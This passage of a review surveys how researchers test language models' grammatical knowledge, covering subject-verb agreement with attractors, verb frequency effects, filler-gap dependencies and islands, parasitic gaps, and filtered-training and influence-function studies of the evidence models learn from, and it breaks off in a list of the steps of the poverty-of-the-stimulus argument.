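Transformers do much better on both kinds of test. In a 2019 study by Yoav Goldberg, BERT chose the right verb form in 97% of Linzen and colleagues' sentences and 83% of Gulordava and colleagues' English nonsense sentences (cited in Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021, *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*). GPT-2 XL scored 96% to 99% when a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb, which rules out the strategy of matching the verb to the nearest noun. Newer models also do very well on MultiBLiMP's English pairs, but these come from ordinary text, in which attractors are rare.

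### Verbs that a model rarely sees

A high score can depend on which verbs the researchers chose. Even in simple sentences like "The author laughs", Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was right every time with "is" and "are" but only 60% of the time with "swims".

The two scores that *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* proposes use a much longer list, with 1,265 verbs for GPT-2. The first is the share of these verbs for which the model prefers the correct form. The second weights each verb by how likely the model is to use it. If c is the beginning of the sentence, and v₊ and v₋ are the correct and incorrect forms of a verb v, the weighted score is

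Σᵥ P(v₊ | c) / Σᵥ [P(v₊ | c) + P(v₋ | c)]

Suppose "be" and "exist" were the only possible verbs after "The keys to the cabinet", and a model gave "are" a probability of 0.6, "is" 0.1, "exist" 0.1 and "exists" 0.2. It gets "be" right and "exist" wrong, so its first score is 50%. Its weighted score is 70%, because it would produce a correct form 70% of the time. A test that used only "be" would give it 100%.

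| GPT-2 XL, accuracy in per cent | Original verbs | All verbs equally | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a complement clause begins ("knew the officer …") | 89 | 65 | 96 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 97 | 77 | 82 |
| Across an object relative clause | 99 | 89 | 95 |

GPT-2 is thus more reliable with the verbs it would use than with verbs in general. The 65% is probably too low, because "experience" in "the officer experience" can be a noun, as in the grammatical sentence "The officer experience is overwhelming". That reading isn't possible when a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb, so the drop from 96% to 76% is better evidence.

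The original verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. BERT gave the incorrect "like" a higher probability than "likes" in "The senators that the skater like are young". But its most probable verbs in that position were "meets", "encounters" and "sees", which are all correctly singular.

These results show a correlation between how likely a verb is and how well a model handles it. To test whether frequency itself causes errors, Wei and colleagues trained new copies of BERT on Wikipedia and controlled how often 60 verbs appeared. They removed every sentence with one of these verbs, then put back a chosen number.

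In one experiment, each verb had equal numbers of singular and plural training examples, from 1 to 10,000 of each. BERT made steadily fewer errors as that number rose. Another experiment kept the number of examples of one form constant and varied the number of the other. The more common the other form became, the more often BERT wrongly chose it. The rest of the training text was almost unchanged, so these experiments show that frequency affects agreement directly.

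Word frequency can have a large effect on which verb form a model prefers. Wei and colleagues also used nonsense sentences to test a BERT trained on the unaltered text. It preferred the wrong form in 2.2% of cases when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and in 62.5% when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common. "Combat", for example, occurs 102 times as often as "combats", partly because it is also a noun.

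BERT had done more than memorise which subjects go with which verbs. If it had only memorised pairs, it would have been wrong half the time when a subject and verb had never occurred in the same training sentence. Its error rate on these new pairs was 8.8% in real sentences and 17.6% in nonsense sentences, compared with 3.3% and 15.6% for pairs it had seen together.

Wei and colleagues suggest that BERT applies a general agreement rule but doesn't always know whether a rare verb form is singular or plural, something it takes roughly 10 to 100 examples to learn. This can't explain the errors that occur because the incorrect form is common. A probe, a simple classifier trained on BERT's internal states, could tell whether the correct form was singular or plural equally well however common the incorrect form was. The experiments don't show whether the frequent form overrides the rule in these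 cases or BERT has no rule to apply.

The frequency of the subject noun seems to matter less. Wei and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Yu and colleagues, which found that language models' grammatical knowledge was no better for frequent nouns than for rare ones.

### How far simple rules can go

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tested how well a model could do without any grammatical structure. They compared BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on about 5 million words of speech to children, with two 5-gram models trained on the same text. One 5-gram model used words and the other used only parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb". They tested the models on BLiMP and Zorro, a similar set with a child's vocabulary.

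At least one 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 paradigms and on about a third of BLiMP's 67. But BabyBERTa averaged 78.9% on Zorro, compared with 63.4% and 57.6% for the 5-gram models. It had learned something that they hadn't, though many individual paradigms couldn't show this.

The researchers also wrote a simple rule for each paradigm. One Zorro paradigm is meant to test islands, but choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" solves it perfectly. The rules averaged 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP, where Llama 3 70B scored about the same. This shows that a high score is possible without grammatical structure, not that Llama uses such rules. The researchers knew the answers and could write a new rule for every paradigm, while a language model learns from ordinary text without information about the test.

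Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger sentences as an alternative to templates. When they scored a 3-gram model with SLOR, it did about as well on these sentences as BabyBERTa and came close to a RoBERTa model trained on 10 million words.

The neural models' scores also varied more than human ratings when only some of the words in a sentence changed. Across the eight versions of each sentence type, human ratings varied by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, while the models' scores varied by 0.45 to 0.55. The models' average scores for each sentence type correlated more strongly with one another than with people's ratings.

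*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* argues that these results may underestimate what models know, because the pairs are not closely matched for meaning. Its message-and-error account also helps explain the greater variation, since changing a sentence's words changes its probability even if its grammar stays the same. Plain log-probability from the 3-gram model varied by only 0.33, closer to people than any neural model, so low variation isn't a good measure of grammatical knowledge either.

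The reply is weaker against the other results. Poor matching affects every model's score, so it doesn't explain why a 3-gram model did as well as BabyBERTa on the same pairs. It is also irrelevant to the simple rules that solve template sets. But most of the neural models in this comparison were small, and the result is weak evidence about models trained on far more text.

### Errors that people make too

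People also make agreement errors after attractors, both in speech and when they judge sentences. Linzen and colleagues cite 1991 work by the psycholinguists Bock and Miller, which found that plural attractors cause many more errors than singular ones. If models made the same errors, this might mean they process agreement much as people do.

The LSTM's errors resemble people's in some respects. Gulordava and colleagues showed Italian speakers the beginning of each test sentence and asked them to choose between two forms of the next word. They chose correctly in 94.5% of real sentences and 88.4% of nonsense sentences, two to three points more often than the LSTM. Both people and the LSTM did worse when a sentence had more attractors, and they tended to have trouble with the same sentences.

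Some of this similarity comes from the sentences themselves. In the nonsense phrase "orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale" ("truly pedestrian orchard of rules"), people and the LSTM both preferred the plural "pedonali", which gives "orchard of truly pedestrian rules". This is scored as an error, but the plural is also grammatical because the adjective can describe the rules instead of the orchard.

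Marvin and Linzen's results show clearer differences between people and models. When the subject was singular, changing the intervening noun from singular to plural lowered people's accuracy by 6 points, from 96% to 90%. When the subject was plural, the reverse change lowered it by only 3 points. This small difference matches the usual human pattern. The LSTM's accuracy fell by 32 points in both cases. Linzen and colleagues' directly trained network also made only slightly more errors when a plural noun followed a singular subject than when a singular noun followed a plural subject.

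The position of the verb also had opposite effects on the LSTM and on people. In sentences like the one about the farmer, the LSTM did much better on "love" than on "swims", while people did somewhat worse on "love". Marvin and Linzen suggest that the LSTM's errors come mainly from nearby nouns, whereas people confuse the subjects of the two clauses.

Even a close match between human and model errors would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Any system that has to store a subject while it processes another noun might confuse the two. A language model also learns from text that contains people's agreement errors, so it may reproduce the pattern of those errors without sharing their cause. Model errors that differ from people's are equally hard to interpret, because a model could keep track of the subject in a way that people don't.

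### Making the shortcuts fail

A convincing agreement test needs sentences in which the known shortcuts give the wrong answer. The following invented examples combine several of them:

| Strategy | The sailors think that the astronomer near the boats combats / \*combat fires | The sailor thinks that the astronomers near the boat are / \*is late |
|---|---|---|
| Find the subject | combats | are |
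| Match the first noun | \*combat | \*is |
| Match the nearest noun | \*combat | \*is |
| Choose the more frequent form | \*combat | \*is |

The second sentence is needed because a model that always chose the singular would pass the first. Researchers should report such conditions separately, since an average of 50% can come from scores of 100% on one and 0% on the other.

Test sentences should use subject-verb combinations that don't appear in the model's training text. Wei and colleagues could check this because they had the whole text. When the training text is secret, using random or rare words makes familiar combinations less likely but can't rule them out.

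Finally, researchers should run an n-gram model and simple rules on the same pairs, because a template can contain a shortcut that its designers overlooked. Even in the two sentences above, a model could choose the right verb by matching it to the first noun after "that". This rule fails on "The farmer that the parents love swims", where it would choose "swim".

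## Do models know where a question word can link to a gap?

Agreement links two words that are both in the sentence, but a question word can link to a position where something is missing. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", the verb has no object after it, and readers understand "what" as the thing the lion ate. Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty position the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. In sentences like these, a filler needs a gap and a gap needs a filler:

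- I know what the lion devoured at sunrise.
- \*I know what the lion devoured the gazelle at sunrise.
- \*I know that the lion devoured at sunrise.
- I know that the lion devoured the gazelle at sunrise.

The filler and the gap can be far apart, as in "I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour last night". But some structures block the link. "\*I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured last night" is ungrammatical because the gap is inside a relative clause. The linguist John Robert Ross described several such structures in 1967 and called them islands.

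It is hard to explain how children learn where the islands are. They hear sentences with permitted gaps, but nobody tells them which gaps are forbidden. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "\*Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" A child who never hears such a sentence might think its absence is an accident. Yet in experiments, children respect some islands from about the age of three. Many linguists infer that children are born with expectations about language that exclude these sentences. This reasoning is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

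Researchers can use language models to test one step of the argument. A model, like a child, learns from sentences without corrections, and nobody builds knowledge of islands into it. If it learns islands from text with about as many words as a child hears, that text contains enough information for a learner without inborn grammar. This wouldn't prove that children learn islands in the same way.

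### Four versions of one sentence

An ordinary minimal pair is not enough for this test. If a researcher compares the surprisal of "at" and "the" after "I know what the lion devoured", "the" might have the lower surprisal regardless of the filler, because it is much more common. Comparing the surprisal of "at sunrise" after "I know what the lion devoured" and after "I know that the lion devoured" controls for word frequency, but it tests only whether a gap needs a filler, not whether a filler needs a gap.

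Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, therefore used all four versions. They combined the four surprisals into a single score, the licensing interaction:

(S(no gap | what) − S(no gap | that)) − (S(gap | what) − S(gap | that))

Here S(no gap | what) is the surprisal of "the gazelle" after "I know what the lion devoured", and S(gap | what) is the surprisal of "at sunrise" in the same place. The first difference should be positive, because an object is unexpected after "what". The second should be negative, because "what" makes a gap less surprising. The overall frequency of "the gazelle" cancels within the first difference. If "what" makes all later words slightly harder to predict, subtracting one difference from the other cancels that effect.

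The following invented surprisals, in bits, show the calculation for an ordinary clause and for an island.

| Continuation | After "what" | After "that" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clause, no gap: … the lion devoured **the gazelle** | 9.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary clause, gap: … the lion devoured **at sunrise** | 8.0 | 12.5 | −4.5 |
| Island, no gap: … they bought the painting that depicted **the harbour** | 8.2 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
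| Island, gap: … they bought the painting that depicted **last year** | 13.1 | 13.4 | −0.3 |

The licensing interaction is 2.5 − (−4.5) = 7.0 bits in the ordinary clause and 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5 bits in the island. The gap in the island is very surprising after both "what" and "that", so this model doesn't treat "what" as a possible filler for it.

A licensing interaction near zero in an island is little evidence that a model has learned the constraint, unless the same model has a high one in ordinary clauses. The 5-gram model in the 2018 study had an interaction of exactly zero in ordinary clauses because the filler was too far back for it to use. If it were tested only on islands, it would seem to respect all of them.

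The effect on objects is usually smaller than the effect on gaps. "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle" can still become grammatical if the next word is "with". A model that has learned the rule may therefore lower the probability of "the gazelle" only slightly.

### Seven kinds of island

Wilcox and colleagues tested Google's large LSTM, which had done badly on agreement with attractors, and the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. Both linked fillers to gaps in subject, object and indirect object position. Extra words between the filler and the gap, such as "your new friend from the south of France", made little difference. Both LSTMs also treated each filler as having only one gap. In "\*I know what devoured at sunrise", where the subject is already missing, the licensing interaction for the missing object was much lower.

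In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) also tested the transformers GPT-2 and GPT-3. They first checked whether the models merely expect a gap somewhere after a filler. In sentences like "\*The fact that Ann knows who the guard saw the thief surprised yesterday", "who" comes before the gap but belongs to a clause inside the subject, so it can't fill a gap in the main clause. In all four neural models, the effect of the filler shrank or reversed in such sentences. Distance alone probably doesn't explain this, because the effect persisted, though more weakly, with up to five layers of clauses between the filler and the gap.

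They then compared gaps in seven kinds of island with gaps in ordinary clauses. The last column lists the neural models whose licensing interaction was not significantly lower in the island.

| Island | Example | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbial clause | \*I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed on the shelf | |
| Relative clause | \*I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted yesterday | |
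| Coordination | \*I know what the man bought the painting and at the antique shop | |
| Embedded question | \*I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted yesterday | |
| Modifier of a noun | \*I know how expensive you bought car last week | GPT-2 |
| Phrase within a subject | \*I know who the painting by fetched a high price | Wikipedia LSTM |
| Clause as subject | \*I know who for the seniors to defeat will be trivial | Wikipedia LSTM, GPT-2 |

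The effect was significant in 24 of the 28 tests. More training text didn't consistently help. Google's LSTM and GPT-3 both showed all seven effects, though GPT-3 learned from more than 100 times as much text. The Wikipedia LSTM failed on phrases within a subject because its licensing interaction was already weak in the ordinary clauses used for comparison.

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy conclude that the argument from the poverty of the stimulus fails for islands. They estimate that the 90 million tokens used to train the Wikipedia LSTM are about as much language as a child hears by the age of eight. But this model lacked two of the seven effects, and children show sensitivity to some islands at the age of three. The study also tests only whether the interaction is lower in an island on average. A model can pass this test and still predict some gaps that speakers reject.

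### A constraint or only complexity?

Sentences with islands are complicated, so a model might lose track of the filler. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy discuss a 2018 study by Chowdhury and Zamparelli that supports this explanation. In that study, neural models gave low probabilities both to sentences that violate islands and to similarly complex yes/no questions, which have no fronted phrase and so can't violate an island. Chowdhury and Zamparelli concluded that the models were responding to complexity and word position.

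One test compares sentences that are equally complex. "I know what Alex said that your friend devoured at the party" is grammatical, but it becomes ungrammatical if "whether" replaces "that". Wilcox and colleagues found a significantly lower licensing interaction with "whether" in Google's LSTM. The interaction was also lower in the Wikipedia LSTM, but the difference narrowly missed significance.

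A stronger control tests whether other information gets into the island. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) and Wilcox, Futrell and Levy both used expectations about gender for this. After "The baroness said they brushed", a model should expect "her hair" more than "his hair". The researchers then put the pronoun inside an island, as in "The baroness said they liked the attendant who brushed her hair". If complex structures blocked all information, the preference for "her" should weaken as well. They found no weakening in relative clauses, adverbial clauses, coordinations, embedded questions or clauses used as subjects. They could not build a matching control for modifiers like "how expensive".

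Researchers can also test whether a model still retains the filler after the island ends. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports that, for Google's LSTM, removing the filler added only about one bit of surprisal to a gap inside an island, but two to five bits to a permitted gap after it. The model had evidently kept the filler in memory. However, the models mostly did not recover the other half of the dependency, which is higher surprisal at an object where a gap should be.

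These controls rule out a general loss of information inside islands. They are weaker evidence of a grammatical constraint, because the two tasks may not be equally difficult. Predicting "her" requires only the gender of an earlier noun, while predicting a gap also requires identifying which position is empty, and complexity might disrupt only that step. A model may also have learned from its training text that "what" does not make a gap inside a relative clause more likely. It would then make the predictions expected under the constraint without having a separate rule for it. The same question is unsettled for people, since some researchers attribute islands in human language to processing difficulty or to how speakers organise information.

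### Gaps that depend on other gaps

A forbidden gap can become acceptable if there is a second gap elsewhere in the sentence. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, tested models on two constructions of this kind. The first is the parasitic gap:

- \*I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon.
- I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon.

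Both sentences have a gap after "talking to", inside the subject. It is acceptable only if "annoy" also lacks an object, so that "who" is both the person John is talking to and the person who will be annoyed. The other construction is across-the-board movement, in which both halves of a coordination have a gap:

- \*I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon.
- I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon.

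Lan and colleagues used templates to make 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. They tested seven models, whose training data ranged from 8.6 million tokens of speech to children to 402 billion tokens of general text. A model passed the direct test if it gave "soon" a higher probability than "you" in a sentence with an earlier "who". For parasitic gaps, GPT-3 passed 40.9% of the time and the next best model 18.1%. For across-the-board movement, the figures were 71.6% and 30.1%.

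The researchers recognised that a model might prefer "you" simply because it is a common word. They therefore added a test based on the difference between two preferences. Let Δ be the surprisal of the continuation without a gap minus that of the continuation with one. A model passes if

Δ(who) > Δ(that)

This is the same as requiring a positive licensing interaction, since both combine the four surprisals in the same way. In the version with "that", the first gap is filled too, as in "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy you soon". Most models did better on this test, but only two large transformers, GPT-3 and GPT-J, scored convincingly high.

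To test whether the smaller models had seen too few examples, Lan and colleagues added 200 sentences with these constructions, or their counterparts without gaps, to Wikipedia text and retrained a transformer on it. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| Construction | Test | Wikipedia only | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | Direct | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Parasitic gaps | Difference | 14.4 | 65.5 |
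| Across-the-board movement | Direct | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| Across-the-board movement | Difference | 56.7 | 97.2 |

The 14.4% is well below chance, so "who" usually made this transformer less likely to predict the second gap. It may have learned the usual pattern of one gap per filler, as the LSTMs had. In "who John's talking to", the filler already has its gap, so under this pattern no more should follow.

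Lan and colleagues take the improvement as tentative evidence that Wikipedia has too few relevant examples, which would support the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. They retrained the model only once, and they acknowledge that a better learner might find other useful evidence in the original text. The added sentences also resembled the test sentences. One of them, "I know who John's friendship with will annoy soon", has the same opening and last two words as many test items. The transformer could have improved largely by learning that "soon" is more likely after "who" and "you" is more likely after "that", without linking either gap to its filler.

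### Cleaner test sentences

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, argue that the original sentences made the models look worse than they were. They give the surprisals for one item, in bits:

| Beginning of the sentence | "you" | "soon" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother … | 4.14 | 22.98 | −18.84 |
| I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother … | 5.77 | 23.34 | −17.57 |

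The model fails the direct test on this item by almost 19 bits, but "soon" is just as improbable after "that". Across all items, continuations with a gap had about 11.5 bits more surprisal on average than those without one. The very low scores on the direct test are therefore poor evidence about grammar. The difference test removes most of this bias, and the model fails it on this item by only 1.27 bits.

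Pistotti and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 to write 40 new items, checked them by hand and kept 33. The new subjects have an unmistakable gap, as in "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely". *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025) describes the same approach, which also requires that the same person could plausibly fill both gaps. On the new items, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 5.6% to 51.5% on the direct test and from 68.8% to 87.9% on the difference test.

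The researchers also compared "who" with "that" in otherwise identical sentences. The last column shows how much "who" changed the surprisal of the words that fill or follow the second gap.

| Gaps | After "The investigators know who/that …" | Effect of "who", in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Both | the story about is likely to damage severely | −2.61 |
| Second only | the story about the politician is likely to damage severely | −3.50 |
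| First only | the story about is likely to damage the campaign | +1.32 |
| Neither | the story about the politician is likely to damage the campaign | +4.22 |

All four effects are statistically significant and in the expected direction. Pistotti and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of fillers and gaps even in these complex sentences. The figures do show that the model still expects a gap after the first one. The licensing interaction at the second gap is 4.22 + 3.50 = 7.72 bits without the first gap and about half that, 1.32 + 2.61 = 3.93 bits, with it.

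But a model could pass all four comparisons without having learned anything about parasitic gaps, by assigning a higher probability to every missing object after "who" and a lower probability to every object that is present. A test of parasitic gaps also needs sentences where a second gap is forbidden, such as "\*I know what devoured at sunrise". Accuracy on the direct choice between "damage severely" and "damage the campaign severely" remains at chance, though the difference in words still affects that comparison.

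### Does one construction help with another?

Questions are one of several English constructions with fillers and gaps. Others include clefts ("It is these snacks that Mary bought today"), topicalisation ("These snacks, Mary bought today") and sentences like "These snacks are tough to buy here". Linguists usually explain all of these with one shared dependency, partly because they obey the same island constraints. A learner that had discovered this dependency could apply what it learned from one construction to the others.

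In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this by retraining the Wikipedia LSTM with 864 sentences added to its training text, half of them clefts and half similar sentences without a gap. The LSTM already handled the basic dependency in embedded questions, clefts and "tough" sentences, which left little room for improvement. The more informative case was topicalisation, which the added clefts did not help the model learn.

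The results for islands were mixed. The retrained model did better on islands in clefts, and in embedded questions the filler no longer had a clear effect on gaps inside an island. But the model became less sensitive to islands in "tough" sentences. The researchers suggest that similarities between clefts and "tough" sentences misled the model.

They then retrained the LSTM with 864 topicalisation sentences instead. It learned that a fronted phrase makes a gap less surprising, but not that the phrase makes an object more surprising. "The cheese" was still more expected in "\*The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week".

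A single licensing interaction can hide such a failure. If the filler changes the surprisal of an object by −1 bit and that of a gap by −4 bits, the interaction is −1 − (−4) = 3 bits, which looks like success even though the −1 has the wrong sign. Howitt and colleagues found this problem in the original LSTM's results for clefts with islands. The combined analysis suggested that the model had learned the island constraints, but the separate results showed that it had learned only the half that concerns gaps. Researchers should therefore report both differences.

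The researchers conclude that the LSTM learns each construction separately. This is good evidence about a small LSTM, but it doesn't show that larger models do the same. A few hundred sentences from one template, in a corpus of about three million, may also be too few to reveal a shared rule.

### Newer and larger models

Recent evidence is more favourable to the models. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) calculated the licensing interaction for 25 transformers with up to 9 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. For coordinated phrases, in which some gaps sound much better than others, the models' scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.54 to 0.80.

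*Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested models' judgements of parasitic gaps in English and Norwegian. GPT-4's answers were almost perfect in English and good in Norwegian. The parasitic gap came before the other gap in some sentences and after it in others, so a simple rule about their order can't explain the result. In "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?", the pronoun "it" fills the parasitic gap and the sentence is still grammatical. If a pronoun fills the gap after "donate money to" instead, the sentence is ungrammatical, because a parasitic gap needs another gap. All the models rejected most sentences of this kind.

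These are prompted judgements, so they don't show whether GPT-4 predicts a parasitic gap when it processes text. Still, together with the high scores of GPT-3 and GPT-J on the difference test, they make it likely that language models can learn the construction.

The failures of the smaller models are harder to interpret. Lan and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a child-sized corpus has too little evidence, and that children succeed because they are born with suitable expectations. But the original test sentences were flawed, and the small models may also be inefficient learners. The success of larger models doesn't show which explanation is right, because they train on far more text than a child hears. The researchers estimate that GPT-3's training text equals about 10,300 years of a child's experience with language, so even a perfect score would not show that a child's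 few years contain enough evidence.

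## What in the training text teaches a model grammar, and how much does it take?

A model's scores don't show where its knowledge came from. Two models could both pass a test of parasitic gaps even if one's training text contained thousands of them and the other's contained none. Searching the training text can show that a construction occurs there, but not that the model learned it from those sentences.

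In filtered training, researchers remove every sentence that contains a chosen construction from a corpus, train a new model on the rest, and test it on the same minimal pairs as a model trained on the full corpus. If the new model's accuracy falls to chance, it needed the removed sentences, but if accuracy stays high, the remaining text was enough to pass the pairs. Wei and colleagues used a variant of this method when they controlled how often particular verbs appeared in BERT's training data.

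Sentences that contain a grammatical construction are direct evidence for it, and related sentences from which a learner could infer it are indirect evidence. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) takes this distinction from research on how children learn language. Both kinds are positive evidence, which shows what is acceptable but not what is wrong.

Removing sentences also changes the amount and mix of text, which could lower accuracy by itself. Researchers therefore train a control model on a corpus with other sentences removed instead. They also have to estimate how many examples their filter missed, because a model might be able to learn from just a few.

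### "A beautiful five days"

English normally puts a number before an adjective, as in "five beautiful days". It also allows "a beautiful five days", where the singular article "a" goes with a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found this construction in only 2,448 of the 11.5 million utterances in a corpus of about 100 million words. They trained transformers on the corpus with and without these examples, repeating other text to keep the number of training tokens the same.

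Their test compares each correct phrase with four faulty versions, such as "\*a five beautiful days", "\*a five days" and "\*a beautiful days". A model passes only if the correct phrase has a higher SLOR than all four. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of 2,027 items, models trained without any examples of such phrases passed 47%, and n-gram models passed none.

Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which is one half to the fourth power. This treats the four comparisons as independent, but they all involve the same correct phrase. If the five scores were in random order, the correct phrase would come first 20% of the time. The 47% result is well above both figures.

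Examples that the filter missed are unlikely to explain this result. In a final check by hand, the filter found 17 of 18 examples, and the one it missed contained a typing error. Misra and Mahowald also trained models on text to which they had added 300 scrambled examples, to counteract any real ones that remained, and the results hardly changed. When they replaced all of the more than 2,000 real examples with a scrambled order like "five beautiful a days", the new models passed only 37% of the equivalent tests for that order, a lower score than models trained without the real construction got on the tests for it.

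To find out what the models had learned the construction from, Misra and Mahowald also removed related phrases from the training text and measured how far the SLOR of unseen examples fell.

| Also removed | Example | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same phrase after another determiner | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a dozen" and similar | a few plums | 55,373 | Large |
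| These, plus plural amounts treated as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | Large |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" | | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text | | 571,874 | Small |

A learner could infer from phrases like "a few plums" and "6 months is a long time" that a plural amount can count as a single unit. The cue in the fourth row is simpler. In the full corpus, an adjective is about 15 times as likely as a number to follow "a" or "an", which favours "a beautiful five days" over "\*a five beautiful days" whatever the model knows about amounts. Only this removal clearly affected a 4-gram model, but that model failed every item, so the cue isn't enough to pass the whole test.

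The models trained without examples also distinguished, to some extent, which adjectives fit. English speakers reject "\*a blue five pencils" because "blue" describes each pencil and not the group, and these models gave such phrases low scores. Training on examples still helped, especially when they were varied. Models trained on 1,224 examples with many different adjectives and nouns generally did better on new phrases than models trained on about as many repetitive ones.

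### Fifteen parts of grammar

One rare construction could be a special case. A chapter of Jumelet's *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a broader experiment, published the same year with Abhinav Patil as first author. The team wrote a filter for each of 15 phenomena from BLiMP. Twelve filters use a grammatical analysis of the sentence, and three detect polarity items. The corpus contained about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia.

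*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, which builds on this work, reports that removing all the direct evidence for a phenomenon generally had modest effects. Leftover examples probably don't explain this, because the filters were deliberately broad and also removed many sentences that weren't direct evidence. But three of the filters, including those for passives and determiner-noun agreement, remove a construction only when it contains words used in BLiMP, so they test whether a model can extend a rule to new words, which is easier than learning the rule without any examples. A small drop in score also means little if models don't learn the phenomenon even from the unfiltered text. For example, models of the same design trained on that text score only 31% on pairs with simple questions.

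Patil's experiment showed that other sentences must be helping, but not which ones. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* looks for them with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one sentence had been missing from its training text:

f(without sentence i) − f(with it) ≈ (1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Here f measures how well the model separates the sentences in a set of minimal pairs, and N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ describes how training on sentence i changes the model's parameters, and q describes how f responds to changes in them. H describes how the effects of these changes interact. Roughly, a sentence is influential if training on it changes the parameters in a direction that improves the model's performance on the pairs.

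The formula is only approximate for neural networks, so the researchers checked it by retraining. For each phenomenon, they set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, and tested the new model on pairs they hadn't used for the ranking. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. They did this for five models with different starting values. In all 75 comparisons, accuracy fell more when they removed the influential sentences than when they removed the random ones, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the same influential sentences lowered accuracy on a different phenomenon by a median of only 0.3 points.

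Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the effect, because removing the sentences that shared the most words with the test pairs did less damage. Sentence structure explains more of it. One BLiMP pair contrasts "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" with the same sentence ending in "\*itself". An influential sentence for this phenomenon was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Like the test sentence, it has a reflexive that agrees with an earlier subject, but it has no relative clause in between. For 11 phenomena where this could be measured, influential sentences were 1.3 to 62 times as likely as random ones to meet the filter's structural conditions.

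Some of this evidence is indirect only because of how the filter works. For pairs like "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "\*Raymond is selling this sketches", one influential sentence contains "those products", a plain example of a determiner agreeing with its noun. It counts as indirect because "products" isn't on BLiMP's word list. The experiment is therefore better evidence for models extending rules to new words and simpler structures than for models deriving rules from unrelated text. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* found only weak learning from indirect evidence.

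The experiment also showed that some high scores depend on a small part of the corpus. The original models scored 82% on pairs in which "only" licenses a polarity item, but removing the 60,000 influential sentences, 2.5% of the corpus, lowered the score by 42 points more than removing random sentences did.

### When both versions are grammatical

Indirect evidence can also shape a preference between two correct sentences. English speakers can say "I gave the dog a bone" or "I gave a bone to the dog", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) asked in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* whether a model learns this tendency from such sentences, called datives, or from English in general.

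They trained transformers on several versions of a corpus of about 88 million words. They then used 2,000 pairs to measure the correlation between the lengths of the two phrases and the model's preference for the order without "to". A more negative correlation means a stronger tendency to put the shorter phrase first.

| Training text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.43 |
| Every dative in both orders | −0.33 |
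| Every dative in the opposite order | 0.03 |
| No datives | −0.24 |
| No datives or other verbs with two phrases after them | −0.22 |

More than half of the correlation remains without datives, so models must learn part of the preference from the rest of the text. The datives matter too, because reversing them all cancels the preference. Yao and colleagues then removed the datives and similar sentences and reordered the phrases in every remaining sentence. Models kept the usual preference when the training text put short phrases first. The preference weakened when the order was random, and it reversed when long phrases came first and each phrase ended with its main word.

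This second experiment makes the explanation much more convincing because it directly changes the suspected source. Removing datives alone shows only that something else in the text contributes.

### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

The argument that children are born with expectations about language depends on how much evidence they hear. Yang and colleagues set it out in roughly these steps:

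1. A learner has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
2. The sentences that the learner hears are limited and sometimes misleading, and most of the competing rules are compatible with them.
3. Children nevertheless reliably find the correct rule.
4. It is unclear how a general-purpose learning method could do this with the same sentences.
5. Children must therefore have inborn biases that are specific to language.

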